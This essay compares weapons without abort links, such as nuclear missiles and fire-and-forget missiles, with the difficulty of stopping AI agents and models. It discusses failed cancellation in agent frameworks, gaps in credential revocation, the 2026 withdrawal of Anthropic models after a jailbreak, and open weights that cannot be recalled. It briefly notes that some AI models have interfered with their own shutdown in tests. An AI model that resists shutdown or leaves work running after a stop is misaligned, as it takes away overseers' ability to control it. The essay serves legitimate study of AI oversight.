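# Weapons that could not be recalled, and what they teach about shutting down AI agents

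## What it takes to stop a weapon or an AI agent after release

An abort channel is any path by which a system's owner can stop or divert it after release. Engineers build one into some weapons but not others. A fire-and-forget weapon needs no guidance or signal from its launcher after launch, and many such weapons cannot receive one. Designers must also decide whether to build an abort channel into AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools, accounts and other agents, often with nobody watching each step.

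The Minuteman III, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the United States keeps in silos, exists both with an abort channel and without one. Each year the Air Force fires a few of these missiles, unarmed, from Vandenberg in California out over the Pacific. It takes them from its fleet of some 400 operational missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests*. The governing instruction, Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), requires planners to pick each one from a representative sample of the deployed force and ranks operational realism second only to safety.

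Crews make one large change to the missile for safety. Grever's *576th FLTS missile handling team prepares ICBM boosters, destruct packages* describes a crew rolling in a Minuteman III from an operational base, opening it and fitting explosive charges along its length. Installing the booster and this destruct package takes about ten days. An officer on the ground can then destroy the missile in flight if it seems likely to leave its planned safety limits. Officers used this power on 1 November 2023, when they ended a flight over the Pacific after an unexpected event during the test, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test provides vital data before termination*.

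A missile that sits in its silo with a nuclear warhead has no such package. A range safety officer, whose job is to protect people from missiles and rockets during tests and launches, could abort the flight of a test missile, which carried instruments instead of a warhead, or even of a space shuttle. (After the Challenger disaster of 1986, one destroyed the shuttle's boosters by remote command.) But "no such postlaunch remote-destruct capability exists on nuclear-armed missiles", the physicist Frankel (1990) wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*.

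### Recall, destruction and the lost link

Everyday speech runs together several quite different ways of stopping a released system.

Recall is an order that brings the system back unharmed. Headquarters can radio a bomber crew on the way to a target, and the plane can turn round, land, and fly again the next day. In a command destruct, the owner sends a coded signal that destroys the vehicle in flight, which is how the November 2023 test ended. In a self-destruct, a timer or sensor on board triggers the destruction without an outside signal. Some anti-aircraft shells burst after a set time in the air if they have hit nothing, so that they don't land live on people below. The lost-link default is what a system does when it stops receiving signals from its controller. Many drones fly back to their take-off point when the radio link drops, but a designer could instead have them land, circle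 or carry on.

Even specialists blur these terms. Molenda, in *Minuteman III Flight Test Terminated After Anomaly Detected*, reports that officers "ordered the ICBM to self-destruct" during a test in July 2018. The order came from the ground, so this was a command destruct. Recall and command destruct both need a working link when trouble starts, and they let someone decide while seeing what is happening. A self-destruct timer and a lost-link default both work with every radio dead, but someone has to set them before release, without knowing how the flight will go.

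### The six steps of a stop

Frankel listed five requirements for destroying a nuclear missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch: detect the launch, relay the information to a control centre, decide to abort, relay the destruct signal to the missile, and tell the other countries concerned in real time.

With small changes, the list fits any released system. His first two items amount to one, since a fault that the people in charge never learn about might as well be undetected. His fourth item combines three steps, because a signal can be sent but never reach the missile, or reach it and trigger nothing. His fifth, stated more generally, is that somebody has to confirm that the stop took place. That gives six steps: detect the fault, decide whether to stop the system, send the order, receive it, carry it out, and confirm that the system stopped.

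A Minuteman III flight on 27 July 2011 shows most of the steps needed to stop a weapon after release, in order. According to Vandenberg Space Force Base, controllers detected an anomaly. The missile exceeded limits that planners had set in advance, so controllers could decide quickly, and they sent the destruct commands. The missile received the commands and its charges worked. Officials could later say where the flight ended, over open ocean northeast of Roi-Namur in the Marshall Islands.

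The steps happen in sequence, so if any one fails, the weapon or agent can't be stopped. A president could learn of a mistaken nuclear missile launch within minutes and decide at once to abort, but the missile has nothing on board to receive the order or carry it out. Detection can also fail. Frankel noted that the satellites that spot ballistic missiles by the heat of their exhaust cannot see cruise missiles, which give off too little heat. He proposed that nuclear-armed cruise missiles carry a small transmitter to announce their own launch.

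Sometimes the equipment to stop a system is in place, but nobody decides to use it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts the case of a man caught at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also reviewed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, and in 340 of those a stop had been available. That share is approximate because two language models did most of the sorting and, as Perez concedes, an unused stop is hard to distinguish from a missing one in borderline cases.

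A stop may work even if no one can confirm it, but the lack of confirmation can still be disastrous. Frankel thought that disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest and simplest method, but he rejected relying on it alone because the country in the missile's path would still see the missile coming and might fire back unless it had proof that the warhead was disarmed.

Weapons are a useful comparison for AI agents because weapons engineers have seen each of these steps fail over decades and left records of the failures, while the record for agents covers a few years. The comparison is limited because a missile is one object in one place. It cannot copy itself or pass its task to another missile, and it cannot interfere with its own shutdown the way some AI models have in tests.

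### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary servers can run the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so users depend on the provider for every answer. If anyone can download the weights, the model may run on anybody's servers.

The model runs inside an ordinary program that gives it the task, reads its output and acts on the result. Perez rightly emphasizes this program, because a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and the email goes out when the program that holds the mail account executes it. The program needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service, and tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. An agent can also start sub-agents that take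 on part of the task, sometimes on another company's machines and with their own credentials.

One organisation seldom controls everything needed to stop an AI agent. Perez observes that the model's developer, the business that deploys the agent and the server operator can each stop only part of the system.

### Where an agent can stop

Ending a task is the narrowest kind of stop. The program ends or suspends a run when a user presses "cancel", a time limit runs out, or a person refuses a request for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names imply in six widely used software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan built tiny workflows from plain functions, with no AI model, and logged exactly when each action took effect to see whether it came before or after the stop.

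None of the six frameworks passed. Five can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only that action's branch of the work. A second action running in parallel went ahead while the human was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. Khan also found that some actions took effect after a framework had reported the run cancelled, and others completed after it had reported a timeout.

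It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Khan ran real models in unmodified frameworks, actions bypassed the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a benchmark of more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger the fault, so ordinary users may seldom encounter it.

Revocation, the withdrawal of the credentials or permissions through which an agent acts, works from the other side. The program may go on running, but the accounts and services it calls no longer accept its keys. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for legal and technical controls on agents, goes further: in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, all the way down the chain of sub-agents. Ordinary systems promise less. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*,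 set out what an operator may conclude from the usual signs that an agent has stopped:

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | Work already under way, and messages already passed on, may still take effect |
| The agent's process has exited | One program on one machine has ended | Remote tasks, queues, timers and credentials may carry on without it |
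| The issuer has revoked a token | The issuer no longer accepts that one key | Other keys derived from it, and jobs that services have already accepted, may remain good |

All three signs can be present while the work continues. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that reserves something with an outside provider and leaves a message in a queue for a remote worker to complete the purchase. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker completes the purchase.

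Zhu and Wang propose that each receiving service refuse any action that relies on withdrawn authority. Shutting down everything the agent ever touched could interrupt a worker that is legitimately serving another owner. In their small set of trial runs, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only cut off the authority at its source. It was blocked when the receiving service also checked the authority.

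Halting the servers ends the computation, whatever state the program is in. On a small scale, the operator can delete the sandbox, the closed environment in which a single agent runs. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, deleting the sandbox in NVIDIA's OpenShell software cuts off the sandbox's supervisor, so a frozen agent cannot resume. On a larger scale, the operator can switch off machines, which also stops whatever other customers were running on them. Neither measure stops a sub-agent on someone else's servers.

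The broadest way to stop an AI agent is to withdraw its model from use. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it hosted them. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but other people's copies will still run.

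Confirming that an agent has stopped takes more work than watching a missile break up, because activity the agent started may continue without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists work that the agent delegated, actions it scheduled, programs it launched and saved instructions that could restart any of these. Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

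Lu wants an independent check after every shutdown to look for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Zhu and Wang would have the check return one of three results: stopped, not stopped or undetermined. A service that doesn't respond counts as undetermined, no matter how long the operator has waited.

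## How fire-and-forget guidance removed the abort link

Few guided weapons carry a separate device for calling off an attack. A crew that can call one off usually does it through the steering. Someone guiding a missile by wire, radio or laser can steer it away from the target, or stop guiding it and let it miss. Engineers built these links to hit targets, and the ability to abort was a side effect. Crews lost that ability once weapons could steer themselves.

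The laser-guided Hellfire, an American anti-tank missile that drones also carry, flies towards a spot of laser light that an operator holds on the target. If a bystander walks into view, the operator can move the spot to an empty field, and the missile will follow if it has enough flight time left to turn. Crews often pick the field before they fire. The operator can divert the missile this way but can't recall it, because it still explodes.

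### Wires, radar beams and gunners

A modern heavyweight torpedo such as the American Mk 48 unspools a thin wire as it runs, and the submarine sends it orders through the wire. The crew can turn it away from a ship they have misidentified, or shut it down. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues on its own.

A free-running torpedo has no link to its crew after launch. NavWeaps, a naval history site, describes the Mk 35, which General Electric developed for the US Navy after the Second World War. Before launch, the crew set how far it would run before searching, which way it would circle, what depths it would search between, and whether it would listen for a submarine or send out pulses of sound. After that, it searched and homed without them. The designers did add a feature to stop it turning back on the ship that had fired it, as some wartime torpedoes had done. But nobody could switch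 it off, because seawater activated its battery, which then ran until it was flat.

In one trial, the destroyer USS Sarsfield fired a Mk 35 at what its crew took to be the target submarine, USS Manta. Sonar operators on both vessels heard a solid hit, but the torpedo had not hit Manta. The review board declared the run invalid, and people talked unofficially about the "snooper submarines" said to lurk around the exercise areas. A guidance wire would have helped only if someone on the destroyer had noticed the mistake in time.

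Air-to-air missiles went through the same change. A pilot who fires the AIM-7 Sparrow, a semi-active radar missile, has to keep the fighter's radar on the target throughout the missile's flight, because the missile homes on the echo. If the pilot realises that the target is an airliner, breaking the radar lock leaves the missile with nothing to follow. The Sparrow's successor, the AIM-120 AMRAAM, carries its own small radar. The fighter can send it updates early in the flight, but once the missile's radar has found a target, the missile guides itself, and breaking the fighter's radar lock no longer stops it.

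The gunner of a wire-guided TOW missile keeps his sight on the target tank until impact, which takes about twenty seconds at long range. At any point during the flight, he can abort the shot by steering the missile into the ground. The gunner of a Javelin locks the missile onto the tank's infrared image, fires, and takes cover, and he cannot change the missile's course after launch.

### What armies got in exchange

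Those twenty seconds were dangerous for the gunner. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli tank crews learned to shoot back at the launch point of a wire-guided Sagger missile, because a gunner who flinched lost control of the missile. A Sparrow pilot faces a similar danger because he must keep flying roughly towards an enemy who may have fired too. A self-homing missile allows either the gunner or the pilot to leave after firing.

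A link also occupies its operator, who can guide only one missile at a time, whereas a crew with self-homing missiles can fire at several targets at once. This mattered a great deal to NATO planners in the 1980s because they expected massed Soviet armour and wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of vehicles an hour, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*.

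Resistance to jamming is a more limited benefit. An enemy can jam a radio link, but not on a missile that doesn't have one. The enemy can still try to deceive the missile's own sensor with decoys or false signals, and there is no longer a human watching who might notice. A wire link is already hard to jam, though it limits range and can snap.

The planners gave up the chance to change their minds after firing. That may have seemed a small loss against columns of tanks on a Cold War battlefield, where most vehicles in the target area would have been the enemy's. The loss became serious when militaries used the same weapons in wars where most vehicles in the target area did not belong to the enemy.

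### Brimstone, Tomahawk and Harop

Britain's Brimstone, an anti-tank missile for fast jets, began as a pure fire-and-forget weapon. The crew of a Tornado could assign it a "kill box", an area in which it would search by radar for vehicles, pick one and strike it. It could do this even when the aircraft had no line of sight to the target. The missile entered service on 31 March 2005, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

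By then British aircraft were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan, where fighters moved among civilians. On Brimstone's radar, a school bus full of children looked much like a pickup truck full of insurgents, according to Defense Media Network. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, so crews could not use the missile. In 2007 the Royal Air Force (RAF) issued an urgent requirement for a laser seeker alongside the radar. The head of the RAF confirmed the work in June 2008, and FlightGlobal (2008) described the seeker's purpose as a "man-in-the-loop" function that would reduce targeting errors and harm to bystanders.

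The RAF wanted the change for Iraq as well as Afghanistan, though accounts often tie it to Afghanistan alone. The new version's first operational flight was over Iraq on 18 December 2008, but none were fired that day. It was first fired in combat in Afghanistan in 2009. CSIS dates that firing to June, while Flight International (2010) places it late in the year.

With the laser, someone again had to hold the spot on each target, so crews in Afghanistan and Libya fired Brimstones one at a time. Cloud, smoke and dust also interfere with the laser but barely affect the radar. The RAF had at first converted only 300 missiles to the dual-mode version, and at one point during the Libyan campaign of 2011 its stock fell to single digits. Two converted missiles came back from Afghanistan with erosion damage, probably from sand or stones. Even so, CSIS gives a hit rate in Libya of over 98 per cent.

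Brimstone kept its fire-and-forget mode. On 15 September 2011, Tornado crews found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha in southern Libya and fired about two dozen missiles at once, each guided by its own radar to a separate target. This was the salvo's first use in combat, according to the British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. The designers had had a similar target in mind thirty years earlier. The maker's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), still lists both an operator-in-the-loop mode for restrictive rules of engagement and a fire-and-forget mode for simultaneous targets. The crew therefore decides before each shot whether it will be able to call the missile off.

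The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which joined the US Navy's fleet in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. Earlier versions flew to the target that planners had loaded. Controllers can switch the Block IV in flight to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates, or have it circle and wait, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the Navy's aviation command. The programme manager gave the reason for the link as "targeting flexibility" in DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, and restraint had little to do with it. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a missile photographed the ground, sent the picture to a fleet headquarters and circled until new instructions came. A commander who changed his mind could use the same link to send the missile into empty desert, but he could not get it back because it cannot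 land.

The cost of the Tomahawk's link is hard to isolate. Block IV cost half as much as the missile it replaced, but the Navy had redesigned the whole weapon, so the saving is little guide to the radio's cost. The cost of a later upgrade to navigation and communications is clearer. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* puts it at about $1.17 billion for 3,992 kits, or some $294,000 a missile, though part of that paid for navigation. The link also gave an enemy something to attack. Defense Update reported that the Navy's shipboard control system went through trial cyber attacks for that reason.

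Israel Aerospace Industries makes two drones that differ in the same way. The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives on the radar and explodes. Its crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar before launch and takes no part afterwards. The Harop, shown publicly in 2009, adds a camera and a two-way link. An operator watches the picture, picks the target and can break off the dive, sending the drone back to circling. The camera lets the Harop attack things that emit no signal, including a radar whose crew has switched it off, so here too the abort link came with a wider choice of targets. But the Harop needs an operator and a working radio link through to the attack, and an enemy can try to jam that link.

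### The link to a hosted model

A hosted AI model has this kind of link even if no one thinks of it as a safety device. Every answer comes from the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse all requests, those from one account, or a single request. It can also redirect requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, alongside Claude Fable 5. When they block a request, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model, much as the Hellfire operator redirects the missile by moving the laser spot.

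The US government made Anthropic cut the link altogether in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, and a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. On Thursday night Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

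Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Both accounts may be true, but neither the talks nor the deadline led to a withdrawal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the formal order later that day in a letter that threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic recorded receiving it at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

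On paper, the order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect at once, leaving no time to find a way to check nationality. The government seems to have expected this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

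Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was out of proportion and that defenders ask AI such questions all the time. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the fault, and had been "overly confident".

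Restoring access to the models took nearly three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the next day Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI systems almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

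The link worked in this episode. Less than five hours after a letter arrived, a model with users all over the world had stopped answering. It was also a full recall, because the models came back intact. But the stop was crude and cut off Americans along with foreigners. It also didn't necessarily stop the work that people had been doing with Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a business whose agent relied on Fable 5 could connect the same program to one of them or to a competitor's.

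It may not have removed the worrying ability either. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, all of them could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. One of the eight models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models for anyone to download, so it could not have done what Anthropic did even if Lutnick had written to it as well.

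### Weights that people have already downloaded

A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down the download page, ask other websites to delete their copies, and keep later versions private. Withdrawing the licence seldom helps, since many open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms. None of these steps removes copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published its WizardLM-2 model and pulled it within about a day because the team had missed a toxicity test that the company required. People who had already downloaded the model put copies back online.

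Governments run into the same limit. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order had no effect on copies of DeepSeek's R1 model that people ran themselves. Weeks later the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Chinese government's line. Perplexity was correcting what it saw as a fault, but someone else can use the same method to remove a model's safety training. Users who download only the weights don't even have to remove the provider's classifiers, because those are separate systems that run on the provider's servers.

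A model with hundreds of billions of weights needs expensive servers, which most users rent, so a government could pressure the companies that rent them out. That won't work for smaller models. In November 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. He could keep the model running without a provider's permission or a network connection.

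Nobody controls a fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin after launch, but a downloaded model has a new owner who can cancel its tasks, take away its passwords or turn off the machine. The developer can no longer do these things for every copy at once. If the new owner is careful, an agent running on open weights may be easier to stop than a hosted one, since one organisation controls more of the parts. But if a criminal owns the copy, the developer can do nothing through the model itself, and the police have to find the machine.

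June 2026 also gave supporters of open-weight models one of their best arguments. Anyone who had built on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening, without notice, because of a dispute they had no part in. The order named foreign users, including citizens of allied countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check their users' nationality. A hospital in Toronto running a downloaded model on its own servers would have had none of these worries. It could also keep patients' records in the building and use the exact version it had tested for as long as it liked.

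This benefit is real, and it comes from the same property that makes recall impossible. A remote switch works for whoever controls it, whether that is a careful developer, a government acting on thin evidence or an intruder who has broken into the provider. Removing the switch protects users from all of them, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The hospital's independence easily outweighs that risk when the model only summarises letters. If a model can break into well-defended computer networks, a developer that publishes its weights is betting that nobody will have reason to withdraw it.

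## Why nuclear missiles have no destruct command

The US Air Force leaves destruct equipment off its nuclear-armed missiles mainly because it fears an enemy would learn to use it. By contrast, a plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1958 allowed nuclear-armed bombers to take off in a crisis and still be ordered home, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

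### General Power's objection

General Thomas Power led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, from 1957 to 1964. He opposed any device for recalling or destroying a missile after launch because it "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon. By "knowledge agents" he presumably meant people with inside knowledge. The journalist Eric Schlosser quotes the remark in *Command and Control* (2013), and *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) repeats it from there. Schlosser adds that SAC refused to fit destruct charges because the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight.

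Without a destruct link, the Soviet Union would have had to defeat the American force missile by missile, hitting hundreds of concrete silos across the Great Plains and finding submarines in the open ocean. A destruct link would have put the same kind of receiver on every missile, so anyone who obtained the codes or found a flaw in the receiver might have defeated the whole force in minutes with a radio transmitter.

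If the Soviet Union had stolen the codes for a destruct command, the United States might not have discovered the theft until it needed the missiles. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviets the keys to Navy cipher machines in the late 1960s, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1985. If someone in his position had sold destruct codes, the United States would have relied for years on missiles that Moscow could blow up.

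The missiles were meant to convince Soviet leaders that attacking the United States would bring about their own destruction. Leaders who thought they held the destruct codes might have attacked, whether or not the codes worked.

SAC saw too little benefit in a destruct command to justify this risk. No American nuclear missile had ever launched by accident, so the command would protect against something that had never happened, while adding a new way the United States could lose a war.

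Test missiles don't raise this problem. *Minuteman III Test Launch Aborted Mid-Flight, Investigation Underway* (Bartz, 2023) reports that the Air Force lost one unarmed missile and had to investigate the cause when it terminated a test flight in November 2023. An intruder who sent the same command would have done no more damage.

### Weight, reliability and credibility

A destruct system also adds weight. Long-range missiles release their warheads in space, each inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it on the way down. A Trident II, the missile on American submarines, now carries about four warheads, and each would need its own antenna, receiver and explosive charge to be stopped after release. Frankel, who proposed such a system in 1990, thought it would reduce the payload only slightly, but he expected the two main costs to be the satellites and the redesign of the re-entry vehicles.

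A destruct receiver could also malfunction and set off its charge by mistake. If that happened once in every hundred flights, a force of 400 missiles would lose about four in a war, which planners could make up with a few spares. A fault common to all the receivers would be much worse, since it could bring down the whole force even if no enemy interfered.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked destruct links for these reasons. They disliked permissive action links even more. These electronic locks prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, and the Navy's weapons still had none in 1990. A lock could stop a captain from firing, whereas a destruct link only let someone else destroy the missile after he had fired it.

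Another objection is that an abort command weakens the threat to launch. If an enemy knows that a president can change his mind after launch, it can use the missiles' half-hour flight to bargain. It might threaten something worse unless the president destroys them, and a president who expected this might hesitate to launch at all.

### How Frankel's destruct link would work

Frankel called his system a "destructive action link". Most of his paper is an attempt to show that an enemy could not exploit it.

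To destroy a missile in flight, its owner first has to know that it has been launched. Radars or sensors near the silos could report a launch, as could the satellites that already watched for Soviet missiles. Those satellites were thought to alert American command centres to a Soviet launch in under a minute, and they could detect American missiles too. Cruise missiles would send a radio signal when launched, and Frankel suggested delaying it to avoid revealing the position of the ship or submarine. The delay would do little harm because cruise missiles fly for hours.

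The destruct signal then has to reach a missile that soon passes beyond the horizon. Frankel proposes relaying it through satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Two or three satellites would cover most flight paths.

Frankel calculated how powerful a satellite's transmitter would have to be. He allowed for 50 separate codes of 32 bits each (a bit is a 0 or a 1), all sent six times, which makes 9,600 bits. The satellite would transmit for only 60 seconds out of ten minutes, so it would have to send 160 bits a second. A receiver for a signal this slow can filter out most radio noise, leaving about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts at room temperature. Frankel wanted the signal to be 100 times stronger than the noise, with a factor of ten for clear reception and another factor of ten to cover losses in the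 equipment.

A dish 40 centimetres across would concentrate the satellite's beam on the Earth, making the signal 158 times stronger than if it spread equally in all directions. The missile's antenna has to work whichever way it is pointing, so it collects only the power that falls on about 8 square centimetres. The satellite therefore needs:

100 × (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ W) × 4π × (4.2 × 10⁷ m)² ÷ (158 × 0.0008 m²) ≈ 12 W

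Sending the destruct signal would take about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. The calculation leaves out jamming, but the country in the missile's path has every reason to let the signal through. A greater concern is that an enemy could easily get a transmitter that powerful too, so the code has to prevent the enemy from using the destruct command.

### Guessing the code or stealing it

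In Frankel's design, the code is a random number stored in the missile, and the charge goes off when the receiver picks up a matching number. He preferred this to an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon". Code-breakers who decipher one encrypted order may learn to read others, but knowing one random number doesn't help them predict another.

A 32-bit destruct code has 4,294,967,296 possible values. A computer could broadcast all of them within seconds, so the receiver must accept only a few attempts. With 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. If each of 400 missiles had its own code and the enemy had 100 tries at each, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 107,000.

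The limit creates a small weakness, because anyone who sends 100 wrong numbers also locks out the owner. An enemy would gain nothing by making an incoming missile unstoppable, but officers who had launched it without orders might.

The owner would change the codes regularly. The missile could generate a new code and send it to the control centre, scrambled with a secret key that both hold. In Frankel's six-bit example, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile compares them one place at a time, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The control centre compares 010011 with the same key and gets 011010 back. Nobody who intercepts the message can work out the code if the key is random, stays secret and is never reused.

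But a spy such as Walker did not have to guess or break anything. His job gave him access to the keys, and when the Navy changed them he sold the new ones. Frankel's main defence against theft was to avoid keeping all the codes in one place. Stealing the codes stored at one missile field would expose only the missiles there. Codes held higher in the chain of command could be split into, for example, five pieces, any three of which would make up the whole code. If each piece were kept at a different site, a thief would have to rob three sites, and the owner could lose two pieces and still stop the missile.

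The president can't scatter launch codes this way, because he may need them after an attack has cut his communications. A mistaken launch would more likely happen while the telephones still worked.

Once the missile receives the right code, something has to destroy it. The charges used in test flights would work during the first few minutes, while the engines are burning, but deciding to destroy the missile could easily take longer than that. Later, a charge on the re-entry vehicle could break it up. Frankel worried that the other country might suspect a faked explosion, so he also considered detonating the nuclear warhead itself, far out in space and at very low power. Satellites could detect the X-rays, which would prove that the weapon was no longer a threat.

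### Who would hold the codes

Frankel's rule was that the people with launch authority must also hold destruct authority, because only they can say which launches are unauthorised. Below that level, different people must handle launching and destroying missiles, since a crew that launched without orders would be unlikely to destroy its own missile. If a president delegates launch authority to a general, the president must delegate destruct authority too. Otherwise, an officer elsewhere could destroy missiles that the general had lawfully fired.

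This rule conflicts with keeping the codes safe. In a review of Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) writes that the United States delegated launch authority in advance, while the Soviet Union refused to. Under the rule, every American commander with launch authority would also have needed the destruct codes, and each commander's headquarters would have been another place where a spy could steal them.

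### The disable code

To address the remaining risk of theft, Frankel added a second code that permanently disables the destruct mechanism. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want an assurance that there was no risk at all. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, they could send the disable code, even before the launch order, which would make any stolen destruct codes useless. Frankel suggested keeping disable codes near the top of the chain of command, so that senior leaders could still destroy a missile that a lower commander had fired through a misunderstanding.

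The disable code protects well against theft, but it removes the safeguard in wartime. If two governments agreed to a ceasefire ten minutes after launch, neither could stop the missiles.

The disable code also has to arrive, and a surprise attack might destroy the command centres but leave some missile crews able to launch. If nobody could send the code, the missiles would fly with their destruct mechanisms on, and the enemy might have the codes to trigger them. Frankel also ruled out disabling the mechanism on missiles launched on warning, after sensors had reported an attack but before anything had landed, because the whole point in that case was to be able to abort. The design therefore best protects a deliberate, well-organised launch and leaves a gap in the surprise attack that SAC most feared.

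### Whether leaders who can abort would launch sooner

A country that launches on warning has only a few minutes to judge whether the warning is real. Frankel calculated that a destruct link would give leaders about 20 more minutes, since they could launch first and abort if the alarm proved false. He thought this would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. He mentioned the worry that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in the air, but thought this was unlikely given the previous 40 years.

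He dismissed the worry too easily, because only the side with the codes gets the extra 20 minutes. The other side's radar shows real missiles coming, and its leaders may fire back before they learn that the launch was a mistake.

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was false. Allen and Levin cite this as a reason to build an abort link, because if he had passed the warning on and his superiors had launched, they would have realised their mistake within minutes and been unable to correct it. But the episode also supports the argument against an abort link, because if those superiors had been able to abort, someone could have urged them to launch first and check afterwards.

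### A promise without equipment

The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised to try to stop a missile launched by mistake. Article 2 of their Accidents Agreement of 30 September 1971 requires each to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owns the weapon must also immediately try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon" before it causes damage.

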